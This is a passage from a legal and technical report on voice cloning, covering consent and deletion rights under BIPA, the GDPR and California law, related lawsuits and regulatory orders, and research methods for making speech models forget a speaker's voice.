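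| Per-person weights | New speech in her voice, for the uses she has accepted | As long as she wants the voice | The company can delete the adapter, if it has kept it separate |
| Base model | Use of her recording to improve a product for other people | As long as the model and its successors are in use | Hard to undo |

BIPA doesn't require a separate signature for each purpose, so one release could cover all three if the notice described each of them. The GDPR is stricter. Under its recitals, consent is presumed not to be freely given if people can't agree separately to different operations where that would be appropriate, or if a service is conditional on consent it doesn't need. A company can train Nora's adapter without adding her recording to the base model's training data, so it should not refuse to make her voice model because she objects to that wider use.

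### Account terms

Many companies ask for all of this at once, in terms of service that few customers read. Such terms were enough in California in September 2026, when Nicholas Robinson's suit against Meta over Messenger calls failed. According to MediaPost, Judge Charles Breyer ruled that Robinson had consented to the alleged collection of his voiceprint by accepting Meta's terms.

Claims under anti-hacking laws, such as Robinson's, usually depend on whether the defendant had permission, and fairly general permission can defeat them, whereas a BIPA claim depends on what the company told the user. If the terms mention voice data but not voiceprints, or omit the specific purpose or period, a user who clicks to accept them still has not received the notice that section 15(b) requires.

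Meta would have trouble arguing that its existing documents gave that notice. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Natalie Delgado cited a Meta privacy notice about voice recordings as evidence that the company collected voiceprints. According to Judge Susan Illston's ruling, Meta replied that the notice concerned its duties under California law, which regulates voice recordings but not voiceprints. If so, the notice can hardly have told users that Meta was taking their voiceprints.

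A company can't easily avoid BIPA by choosing another state's law in its terms, either. Illston's decision to apply Illinois law followed a 2016 ruling about Facebook's face recognition, in which the judge said enforcing Facebook's choice of California law would write the Illinois policy "out of existence". Federal judges in Illinois have since refused to enforce similar clauses in suits against Amazon and the exam software company Respondus.

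Terms of service might still work in Illinois, because BIPA doesn't require the notice to be a separate document. A user who clicks "I agree" below terms that name the voiceprint, the purpose and the period has arguably signed a release, although a plaintiff could object that consent buried in fifty pages is not "informed". The same approach would almost certainly fail under the GDPR, which requires a written request for consent to be clearly distinguishable from the rest of the document.

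### People who never opened an account

A company's account terms can't supply consent from someone who never accepted them. In November 2025 Katelin Cruz, an Illinois resident, joined a nonprofit group's online meeting where someone was using Fireflies.AI, an assistant that joins calls, transcribes them and labels who is speaking. A month later Cruz sued the company. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, she alleges that the assistant made and stored a voiceprint of her, although she had no account and had signed nothing. She also alleges that Fireflies has no public policy for destroying voiceprints.

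A similar suit against Zoom followed on September 25, 2026. Richards (2026), in *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*, reports that guests without accounts allegedly saw only a pop-up announcing that Zoom's AI Companion was on. Such a notice doesn't mention a voiceprint, a purpose or a time period, and staying in the meeting is not a signature.

The plaintiffs also tested whether Zoom's technology recognises voices. They used Scribe, a developer tool that Zoom reportedly describes as using the same technology, and gave it audio of a meeting they had recorded and short unlabelled samples of the speakers' voices. According to the complaint, Scribe matched every sample to the right person by voice alone. Because the test involved so few speakers, it is better evidence that the software measures voices than that it could identify a stranger.

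Zoom allegedly relied on meeting hosts to get consent. This is risky under BIPA, because the duty falls on the company that collects the voiceprint, and the release has to come from the speaker or her "legally authorized representative", not from a host. A company can ask hosts to pass on its notice and collect signatures, but if a host forgets, the company has no release.

No court is known to have decided whether these assistants violate BIPA. In August 2026, a California federal judge dismissed some claims in a related suit against the transcription company Otter.ai but allowed the claims about biometric voice data to proceed, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

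Even a careful company would find it awkward to ask for consent first, because software that recognises which speakers have agreed has to measure every voice in the room, including those of people who have not. In online meetings, each participant's audio usually arrives over a separate connection with a name attached, so the software can label speech without analysing anyone's voice, unless several people share one microphone.

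People may also feel unable to object. Epstein Becker Green's lawyers point out that participants may stay silent rather than disrupt a meeting, particularly at work. They also describe a patient's lawsuit alleging that a California medical group secretly recorded consultations with an AI note-taking tool and falsely documented that patients had consented. If the allegation is true, a written record is not always good evidence of consent.

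### Default settings and the Yoti decision

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has described faulty consent in more detail in a case about faces. On 10 March 2026 it fined the digital identity company Yoti €950,000, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Spanish Data Protection Agency imposed a total fine of EUR 950'000*. Yoti's app compares a user's face with the photograph on an identity document and creates a template, a set of numbers describing the face. It stores the template to confirm later that the same person is using the account.

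Spain's AEPD fined Yoti €500,000 for unlawful processing of special category data, €250,000 for keeping data too long and €200,000 for invalid consent, according to Biometric Update's *Spain’s AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations*. The AEPD rejected Yoti's argument that it only authenticated users and did not uniquely identify them, which suggests that a voice company's check on returning customers would also fall under Article 9 of the GDPR.

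The AEPD found three main problems with how Yoti obtained consent:

- The app allowed the use of people's biometric data for research and development by default. As datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, explains, consent requires a clear affirmative action, so a setting that users have to switch off doesn't count.
- Users could accept the privacy policy without opening it.
- The app accepted users as young as 13 but relied on a ticked declaration that they were of legal age, and the AEPD found no information about how Yoti treated minors' data differently.

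The first of these is close to the distinction between cloning Nora's voice and training a base model on it. A voice company that relies on consent would make the same mistake if it added customers' recordings to its training data unless they objected.

The AEPD separately objected to Yoti's keeping location data for five years and liveness-check videos for 30 days, and to its use of fraudulent identity documents to train software. It also considered storing face data for account recovery disproportionate, since a user might never need to recover an account. *Biometric Update* fairly asks how recovery could work with nothing stored, which the AEPD did not answer. A voice company has a weaker excuse for keeping an adapter in case a former customer returns, because it could ask her to record herself again.

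Yoti has six months to show that it complies with the GDPR. It rejects the decision and says it has begun an appeal, so a court may disagree with some of these findings.

### How providers check

A well-written release doesn't protect Nora if someone else signs it. Anyone with a clip of her voice can claim to be her, or to have her permission, so the provider has to decide how thoroughly to check that claim.

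Google has one of the more demanding consent systems for custom voices. According to Loevy & Loevy's *Marin v. Alphabet, Inc* (2026), the complaint in the Illinois journalists' case against Google, customers who want a custom voice must supply a recording in which the speaker claims ownership of the voice and consents to Google's using it "to create a synthetic voice model". Google also reviews proposed uses to confirm that the voice actor has agreed. By contrast, the plaintiffs allege that Google asked nobody for consent for its base models. The recorded statement would make a good electronic signature in Illinois, but the quoted wording gives no time period for the use, so Google would have to state one in an accompanying written notice.

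ElevenLabs' Iconic Marketplace, which licenses the voices of famous people, requires approval from the rights holder, who therefore has a say over particular uses as well as over whether a clone exists. This is practical for a few celebrities whose fees can pay for the approval work. Cheaper services have often asked customers only to tick a box saying they have permission.

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning products. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a ticked box or a similar declaration, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the researchers got past this by playing the audio from a computer, as NBC Miami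 reports. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which NBC Miami describes as somewhat effective because an impostor would first have to clone the voice on another service. That would not be very hard, since four of the other services asked only for a declaration.

Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account, according to Claburn, a reporter at The Register. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* calls for a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent and suggests that products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer protection law. The assessment tested six products with one employee's voice, which is a small sample but enough to show that a check is missing or easy to defeat. It did not measure how often customers clone people without permission.

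Speechify appears to have changed its consent process since then, but there is little evidence of improvement. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared in July, describes new tests of the service. Speechify now shows customers a script to read aloud as well as a box to tick, but the testers found that neither step verifies consent. The complaint is an advocacy group's case against a single company, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison across all six.

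PatientDesk AI's check is stronger because it compares the uploaded voice with a fresh reading. But people who run open models on their own computers face no check.

Comparing voices also creates a legal problem. The company has to compute an embedding of Nora's voice to discover that a customer has uploaded a recording of her instead of himself. She has signed nothing, so the company may violate section 15(b) while protecting her, and it would struggle to find an exception under Article 9. A court might well be reluctant to punish a company for this, but BIPA has no general exception for fraud prevention. The company can avoid the problem by paying an employee to check a spoken statement by ear.

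### Children, people losing their speech, and the dead

When a speaker can't consent, someone else has to decide. BIPA allows a "legally authorized representative" to receive the notice and sign the release, but doesn't define the term.

A parent would normally give consent for a child. Under the GDPR, a parent must give or authorise consent to an online service offered directly to a child under 16, though member states may lower that age to as young as 13. The company must make reasonable efforts to verify that a parent has done so. Consent is more complicated in schools, because pupils may have to use the software their school has chosen. Loevy & Loevy note that Google paid $8.75 million in October 2025 to settle claims that it had built voice and face models from Illinois schoolchildren using its education software, without notice or consent.

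A parent's signature also has effects long after the child is old enough to decide for himself. A voice clone of a nine-year-old will not sound like him at 19, which limits the risk of someone using it to impersonate him as an adult, but it could still embarrass him or deceive his grandparents. Consent that expires after a short period, and that he can renew when he is old enough, would suit a child's voice better than consent that lasts as long as the account.

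People losing their speech can usually still decide for themselves. Motor neurone disease impairs speech more often than judgment, though a minority of patients develop dementia. The main difficulty is timing, because a patient may record her voice years before she needs the model. She can settle in advance who may type for her and whether her family may use the voice for anything else. If she has not done so and can no longer decide, a relative with authority over her medical care probably cannot also approve the use of her voice in an advertisement.

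Her need for the model doesn't invalidate her consent, since patients often consent to treatment they badly need. But that need gives the company considerable power over her. If the company also demanded that she let it train its base model on her recordings, her agreement would be hard to defend as a free choice.

The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, and BIPA doesn't mention them. An executor might count as a legally authorised representative under BIPA, but the Illinois legislature was concerned about identity theft and people's willingness to use biometric payments, which suggests it had the living in mind. Likeness laws often give the heirs of well-known people clearer rights.

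BIPA could also require a company to delete a voice model that someone consented to and wanted kept after her death. If Nora's adapter is a voiceprint, a company must destroy it within three years of "the individual's last interaction" with the company, even if the adapter still serves its purpose. Suppose she has a model made so that her grandchildren can hear her after she dies. Their use of it doesn't seem to count as an interaction by her, so the company might have to delete it three years after she last used the service. She could avoid this by giving her family a copy, since BIPA allows disclosure with her consent. But her relatives would then possess the adapter, and the same limit could apply to them if BIPA still protected her voice.

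### How much consent can protect

Consent is a poor safeguard for people who risk losing work if they refuse. The call-centre worker needs her job, and an actor who rejects a cloning clause may lose the part to someone who accepts it. Consent also works badly when nobody can foresee how a recording will be used. Nora could not have considered voice cloning when she agreed to appear on a podcast years ago, and a developer that trains a base model today doesn't know what products it will build on it. On this view, asking for more signatures mainly protects companies, which can point to the form when something goes wrong.

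Stricter requirements for consent can address some of these problems. The GDPR does not accept consent from someone who had no real choice, and it lets people withdraw consent to a use they did not foresee. Other rules apply whatever the person signed. The AEPD fined Yoti separately for keeping data too long, and BIPA requires reasonable security even for a customer who has signed a release. BIPA's ban on profiting from voiceprints goes further because it applies even with consent, which could restrict actors who want to license their voices.

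Consent is also difficult to replace, because a provider that doesn't ask the speaker has little way to tell whether a clone is welcome. When future uses can't be foreseen, it is better to ask for consent more often and for narrower uses. This is feasible for an adapter, because the company that stores it processes every request and can refuse uses the speaker has not approved. It is much less feasible once a customer has downloaded the weights. It is hardly possible for a base model, because each speaker's recordings affect every product built on it.

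## What a right to deletion reaches

Suppose Nora no longer wants a voice model and asks the company to delete everything it made from her voice. The recording, any stored embedding and the adapter are separate files, so an employee could easily delete all three. The base model is harder, because it may have learned a little from her old podcast and every other customer relies on it. BIPA, the GDPR and California's privacy act all limit how long a company can keep her data, but they differ on whether she can demand deletion and on what counts as deletion.

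### Illinois sets a timetable

BIPA gives Nora no right to demand deletion, but section 15(a) sets deadlines for destroying biometric identifiers and information. One deadline falls when the "initial purpose for collecting or obtaining such identifiers or information has been ...".

The word "initial" helps her if the company computed an embedding to check her identity before making the adapter. That purpose ended with the check, so the company can't keep the embedding because it later decides to use it to recognise her when she phones. The other deadline, three years after her last interaction with the company, is less useful against the developer that took her podcast from the web, because she has never dealt with that developer and there is no last interaction to count from. The developer also gave her no notice of its purpose, so it can later describe that purpose however it likes.

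A larger gap is that section 15(a) covers only biometric identifiers and biometric information. If a recording is not a voiceprint, the company can destroy the embedding and the adapter on time and keep the recording. PatientDesk AI trains an adapter in about two minutes, so a company that kept the recording could recreate Nora's voice model almost at once, although it might need a new release from her first. BIPA does require companies to permanently destroy the data it covers, so removing her name from the file is not enough.

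### Article 17 of the GDPR

Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people a right to erasure "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. Four of them matter most for Nora:

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- She has withdrawn her consent, and "there is no other legal ground for the processing".
- She has objected to the processing, and the company has no "overriding legitimate grounds" to continue.
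- The company processed the data unlawfully.

The other two grounds cover data that a company is legally required to erase and data that an online service collected from a child. A man whose parents had his voice cloned when he was nine could rely on the latter ground as an adult.

The ground for deletion Nora needs depends on the company's legal basis. If the company relied on her consent, it must delete the adapter once she withdraws that consent. If it relied on a contract, it can keep the adapter for as long as it needs it to perform the contract. This difference matters much more to an actor who has licensed her voice for five years than to a customer who can close her account.

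Article 17 also has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, scientific research and legal claims. The exception for legal claims is probably the most useful to a voice company, because it could justify keeping the recording in which Nora gave her consent in case she later denies it. The company would still have a sample of her voice but could use it only as evidence. The research exception applies only if erasure would probably "render impossible or seriously impair" the research, which is hard to argue for one voice among thousands.

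If the company has published Nora's adapter for anyone to download, it must take "reasonable steps" to tell others who are processing copies that she wants them erased. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. The company doesn't have to get the copies back, and it may not know who has them.

Nora can ask the base model's developer to erase its copy of her podcast, but Article 17 covers the trained model only if its weights are personal data. Even then, a developer that relies on legitimate interest can argue that its grounds for keeping the model override her objection.

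### California and AI systems that can output personal information

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has so far let people delete only information that a business collected from them. That right does not cover a podcast that a developer scraped from a website or bought in a dataset. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, calls this a loophole in *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) and notes that Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey already have the wider right. A new law, SB 923, will let people delete information that a business has collected "from or about the consumer", according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). The change takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Sourcepoint, *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)*, 2026).

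Under an earlier amendment, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Nora's adapter fits that description well because, together with the base model, it produces speech that people can link to her. The company might argue that it made the adapter and never "collected" it, but that reading would leave the amendment with very little effect, because companies always make their own AI systems or get them from someone who did.

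The base model raises a harder question, because it can produce Nora's voice only when someone supplies a sample. A change in the legislature's wording may also matter. An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks", whereas the final text refers to "systems" and does not define them. The technology trade group CCIA (2024) asked for a veto, calling the phrase about AI systems "inaccurate and misleading". It also objected to the missing definition, which seems a fair complaint.

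Francis, Do and Gray note in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that a system can include the filters around a model as well as the model itself. They cite a legislative analysis suggesting that a company could meet a deletion request by filtering inputs and outputs, leaving the person out of the training data, or fine-tuning or editing the model to stop it producing the information. On this reading, the developer could keep its base model and block Nora's voice. But if the law treats the model itself as containing the information, a filter may not be enough.

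Francis and colleagues also observe that a filter has to retain some personal information to recognise what it should block. This is especially awkward for voices, because the developer would have to keep an embedding of Nora's voice to reject uploads of it. SB 923 lets a business that got someone's data from a source other than that person keep "the minimum data necessary" to ensure that the data stay deleted. This might cover the embedding, but BIPA has no similar allowance.

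California also defines deletion more loosely than Illinois. The regulations in CPPA (2026), an older abbreviation for the same regulator, let a business erase the information, deidentify it or aggregate it with other people's. A business can't realistically deidentify Nora's adapter while it still sounds like her. A base model's developer could argue that training has already aggregated her speech with everyone else's, which is plausible for one podcast but less so for two hundred audiobooks. The business normally has 45 days to respond, and it can leave data in backups until it next restores or uses them.

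The CCPA may also not help Nora if the voice company is small, because it mostly covers larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. It also excludes publicly available information, which might include the podcast. That exclusion doesn't apply to biometric information collected without a person's knowledge, but the statute defines biometric information as characteristics used, or intended to be used, to establish identity. A developer that only generates speech would argue that it doesn't use voices for that purpose or intend to.

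| | Illinois | European Union | California from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Can probably stay, unless a court treats it as a voiceprint | Must go on request, unless an exception applies | Must go on request, though a public podcast may be exempt |
| Speaker embedding | Must go when its initial purpose ends | Must go on request | Must go on request, unless the company needs it for security, for instance |
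| Per-person weights | Must go on the same timetable if they are a voiceprint | Must go once she withdraws consent or the contract ends | Must go on request |
| Base model | Can probably stay | Can stay if it is anonymous; otherwise disputed | Unclear; a filter or aggregation may be enough |

### One customer's file and everyone's model

Per-person weights are the easy case for deletion because each file belongs to one person. Deleting Nora's adapter doesn't affect other customers. The company also has to delete any backups and the copy loaded on a graphics processor. If it merged the adapter into a base model, it has to subtract the adapter or delete the merged copy. It also needs to delete her reference clip, or a service that falls back on zero-shot cloning, as PatientDesk AI's does, could still generate speech in her voice.

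To remove all influence of Nora's podcast from the base model, the developer would have to retrain the model without it. For a model the size of PilotTTS, this would mean processing about 200,000 hours of speech again to remove one hour. The developer could handle many requests in one retraining, but her data would stay in the model until then. Engineers are also trying to remove a voice from a model without retraining it.

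Retraining would also affect the other customers, because adapters fitted to the old base model's weights would not work with the new one. If the company has 10,000 customers and follows PatientDesk AI's practice of deleting recordings after seven days, it would have to ask nearly all of them to record themselves again. At three minutes each, that is 500 hours of reading aloud. The computing would be a smaller problem, since training the new adapters would take about two weeks on a single graphics processor.

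Deletion is even harder once other people have copies of a model. Anyone can download open speech models such as F5-TTS, and a developer that retrains its own copy can't change the copies on other people's computers.

### When the training itself was unlawful

Nora's position in Europe is stronger if the developer had no legal basis for using her podcast. She can then ask for erasure on that ground, and an authority can order it without a request from her. According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, authorities can respond to unlawful training by fining the developer, temporarily restricting the processing, or ordering the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If the developer can't erase only that part, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

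Any such order has to be proportionate. An authority can consider the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It can also consider that the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

The Opinion considers three scenarios for what happens to the model afterwards. In one, the developer runs a model that still contains personal data. Authorities decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes this use unlawful too, and if the developer relies on legitimate interest, the unlawful training counts against it. In another, a different company runs the model. A voice service that builds its product on someone else's base model should have checked where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had already found an infringement, rather than relying only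 on the developer's assurances.

The remaining scenario is much more favourable to developers. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but made sure it was anonymous before anyone used it, the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. A company could scrape podcasts illegally and keep the resulting model if it could prove that the model retained nothing about any speaker. Authorities could still act against the training, and the EDPB's list of measures includes erasing the model. But the Opinion doesn't explain how an authority could justify destroying a model whose use is lawful. National law may be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian rule that prohibits using data processed in breach of data protection law.

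### The Alexa case

In May 2023 the US Justice Department sued Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa, and filed a proposed settlement. It was acting for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Alexa stores each request as an audio file and a written transcript. Amazon had repeatedly told users they could delete their recordings. But according to the FTC, it kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion, and even then did not delete the transcripts from all its databases.

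More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which contained their name, birth date and gender. The FTC said Amazon kept transcripts linked to a child's account in a form it could use to develop products. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children. Amazon also allegedly gave 30,000 employees, many of whom did not need it, access to users' recordings for at least a year. Amazon discovered in early 2018 that it was failing to delete location data properly, but did not fully fix the problem until early 2022.

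The complaint alleged that Amazon had broken a federal rule on the data of children under 13 by keeping recordings for longer than it reasonably needed them, not honouring parents' deletion requests, and not telling parents the truth about deletion. It also accused Amazon of deceiving adult users. Claims Journal (2023) reports that Amazon disagreed with the FTC's claims and denied breaking the law, but agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty. Amazon also had to delete inactive child profiles and set up a privacy programme for location data.

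Once someone has asked Amazon to delete voice or location data, the settlement order in *United States v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2023) bars the company from using that data to create or improve any "data product". The order defines a data product as "any model, derived data, or other tool" developed using such data. An embedding or an adapter would clearly qualify, as would a base model.

However, WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023) describes the ban as a prohibition on "subsequently using" the data. Amazon did not have to destroy the speech models it had already trained. Under a similar order, Nora could keep her recording out of the next base model, but the current one would stay in service.

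### Orders to delete voiceprints and models

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, received the clearest order to delete voiceprints themselves. It had asked callers to repeat a phrase so it could recognise their voices on later calls, but had not properly told them they could refuse. In May 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection authority, ordered HMRC to delete the voiceprints of everyone who had not given explicit consent, about five million people. Each voiceprint was a separate record, so HMRC could delete those and keep using the system for callers who had consented.

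The FTC has gone further by requiring companies to destroy models. It first did so in 2019, when it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from data illegally collected from Facebook users, according to Mintz (2024). Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, is closer to Nora's situation. Everalbum had turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The FTC required it to delete those people's photos and videos, face embeddings made without express consent, and face recognition models. These correspond quite closely to Nora's recording, her embedding and a model trained on many people. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company said it had already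 deleted its training data and algorithms.

Two later settlements extended the remedy. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, had to delete its images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same.

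These cases are weaker precedents than they may look. The companies settled, so no court had to decide whether destroying a model was an appropriate remedy. None of the models supported thousands of other businesses the way a shared speech model can. The words "in whole or in part" would cover a base model even if Nora's podcast was a tiny fraction of its training data, but the FTC has not applied them to a case like that.

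Regulators have continued to consider this remedy, though the FTC now seems less willing to use it. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a scoring model built with data on Kakao Pay users who had not agreed to the transfer. In March 2026 the FTC settled, without a fine, with the dating site OkCupid, which had given three million users' photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the order prohibits OkCupid from misrepresenting how it handles personal data. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted the photos, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Clarifai said it had also deleted the models trained on them.

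On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was seen as one of "the more extreme measures". He said all options were still available, but a remedy had to solve the problem (Law360, *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*). The agency had already set aside a 2024 order against the AI writing service Rytr, partly because the order burdened innovation (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, 2025).

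### Whether to spare a shared model

The case against destroying a shared voice model is strongest for customers who can no longer speak. A patient with motor neurone disease may have made her adapter while her voice was still clear. If the company has since deleted her recordings, the adapter is its only remaining record of that voice, and it doesn't work without the base model. Destroying the base model could therefore leave her permanently without that voice. Nora would gain little, because any other zero-shot model could still clone her voice from a clip. Nora's request alone would hardly justify such an order under the EDPB's factors.

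But sparing every shared model would reward developers for training unlawfully. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* argues that a company that keeps using a model built without proper consent can "act improperly and still keep the gains". The proportionality argument also gets stronger as the wrongdoing grows. A developer that took the voices of 200,000 people probably has a more expensive model and more customers than one that took twenty, so it can point to more harm from deletion. Fines can remove some of the profit, but the developer may treat them as the price of the data.

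The objection is convincing when one speaker among thousands wants her podcast removed, but much less so when a developer had no legal basis for most of its training data. In that case, an authority could give the developer a deadline to train a replacement on lawful recordings, ban new sales until it has done so, and let existing customers use the old model in the meantime. Patients who can't record themselves again might need access for longer, or clips of their old voices made with the old model before it is deleted. These measures would remove much of the commercial benefit without taking anyone's voice away, but they would not work for a model already released for download.

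## Whether a speech model can be made to forget a voice

Training a replacement model without Nora's podcast removes her recording completely, but a zero-shot model can still imitate her from a clip. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim and colleagues trained a version of Voicebox, Meta's zero-shot model, on about 50,000 hours of speech from 7,000 people, then trained it again from scratch without ten of them. When they gave the retrained model three-second clips of those ten people, the similarity between clip and output, as measured by an encoder, fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. On the same encoder, two real recordings of one person score 0.66 on average, and recordings of two different people score 0.09.

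*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the effect of particular training data on a model's parameters, from suppression, which stops a model from producing certain outputs. Removal doesn't guarantee suppression, the paper warns, since a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still be able to draw something that looks like him. Retraining without Nora's podcast is removal, while speaker unlearning, despite its name, is mostly suppression.

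### Training a model to answer with random voices

Kim and colleagues wanted a model that still copied everyone else but responded to a forgotten speaker's clip with a different voice. The substitute voice also had to vary. If the model only lowered Nora's pitch, for example, someone could raise it again and recover her voice.

Their main method, teacher-guided unlearning (TGU), uses the fact that Voicebox can generate speech from text alone. Without a clip, it produces a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from. The training works as follows:

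1. The developer makes two copies of the trained model and freezes one, called the teacher.
2. The teacher receives a sentence without a clip and generates it in a random voice.
3. The other copy receives the same sentence with a clip of the forgotten speaker. Software adjusts its parameters to bring its output closer to the teacher's.
4. In between, this copy continues ordinary training on other speakers, so that it can still imitate them.

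The two kinds of training error add up to a single objective:

L = 0.2 × L_remain + 0.8 × L_forget

Only about a fifth of the training samples came from forgotten speakers, but their errors carried four times the weight.

A simpler method, sample-guided unlearning (SGU), joins a forgotten speaker's clip to a real recording of someone else and trains the model to generate the second part. Voicebox normally fills a gap using the sound on both sides, so having sound on only one side makes the task harder.

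Kim and colleagues tested both methods on ten speakers, with about 20 minutes of audio each, and compared them with retraining and three other methods. The first, fine-tuning, continued training the model on everyone except the speakers to be forgotten. The second, negative gradient, reversed the usual training step for the forgotten speakers, which made the model worse at predicting their speech. The third, selective KL, pushed the model's output for those speakers away from the original model's output.

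| Method | Similarity, forgotten speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Word errors, forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retraining without them | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% |
| Negative gradient | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Selective KL | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

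A low similarity score is not enough to show that a model has successfully forgotten a voice, because noise also scores low. With Selective KL, the model learned to produce noise, and a speech recogniser got nearly half the words in its output wrong. TGU produced clear speech that resembled the forgotten speaker about as little as a stranger's voice would.

Twenty-five listeners agreed, rating the similarity between forgotten speakers and the model's output at 4.44 before TGU and 1.28 after it on a five-point scale. They rated the sound quality of that output 0.45 points lower after TGU, on a scale from −3 to 3, but heard almost no change in quality for other speakers. TGU also made the voices the model generated without a clip slightly less varied, and made the model slightly worse at repairing noisy recordings.

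### Measuring randomness with spk-ZRF

Kim and colleagues also introduced a metric called speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting (spk-ZRF), which is meant to show whether the substitute voices are random. For each of n test sentences, the unlearned model generates speech from a speaker's clip, and the original model generates the same sentence with no clip. Software computes a speaker embedding of each output and converts the two embeddings into lists of probabilities, pᵢ and qᵢ. The score is

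spk-ZRF = 1 − (1/n) × Σ JSD(pᵢ, qᵢ)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical lists and grows as they differ. With mᵢ as the average of the two lists, it is

JSD(pᵢ, qᵢ) = ½ KL(pᵢ ‖ mᵢ) + ½ KL(qᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

where KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over all entries. A score near 1 means that the unlearned model's voices are close to the ones the original model generates at random.

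TGU raised the score for forgotten speakers from 0.846 to 0.871, while selective KL lowered it to 0.810. These differences are hard to interpret because the original model scored 0.857 for other speakers, whose voices it was copying faithfully, and that is only 0.014 below the score for TGU's near-random voices. The formula also compares outputs in pairs and doesn't measure whether the unlearned model's voices differ from one another. A model that always used the same average-sounding voice could score well, because that voice would be fairly close to most random ones. The similarity scores and the listening test are better evidence that TGU works.

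### Steering a model while it speaks

Lee and colleagues built TruS on F5-TTS. As the model generates speech, TruS changes its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes, without changing its parameters.

TruS first needs a picture of an average speaker. The software runs clips from 30 people through the model and averages their activations at each layer and each step of generation. When someone asks for speech in Nora's voice, it subtracts this average from her activations. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction s that represents what is distinctive about her. The software then changes each activation x to

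x′ = x − α(x · s)s

Setting α to 1 would remove exactly the part of x that points in Nora's direction. Lee and colleagues set it to 1.2, which subtracts slightly more than that. The software skips layers where her activations are already close to the average, because changing every layer caused more word errors and only slightly more suppression.

The method needs only one recording of Nora and no training, so it works about equally well whether or not the model was trained on her voice. Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten speakers outside it. The word error rate for the speakers outside the training data rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. In a separate test with actors, the output kept nearly all of the emotion in the original clips.

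A similarity of 0.477 is probably too high to protect Nora. In the same experiments, SGU's output scored only 0.106, a rough guide to how an unrelated voice scores on this encoder. Lee and colleagues ran no listening test, so it is unclear whether her family would still recognise her.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, TGU worked much less well on F5-TTS than it had on Voicebox in Kim and colleagues' tests. Similarity was still 0.510 for forgotten speakers, and it fell from 0.678 to 0.549 for other speakers. Either TGU transfers badly to other models or this version needed more tuning. However, TGU can handle speakers from outside the training data, and Lee and colleagues are wrong to say it can't. Kim and colleagues had tried it on one such speaker, and similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186.

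### Recognising whose voice to refuse

TruS leaves other customers' speech unchanged only if the software identifies whose voice is in each clip. Lee and colleagues propose keeping a pool of embeddings of people who have opted out, but in their results they assume that the software always recognises those people correctly.

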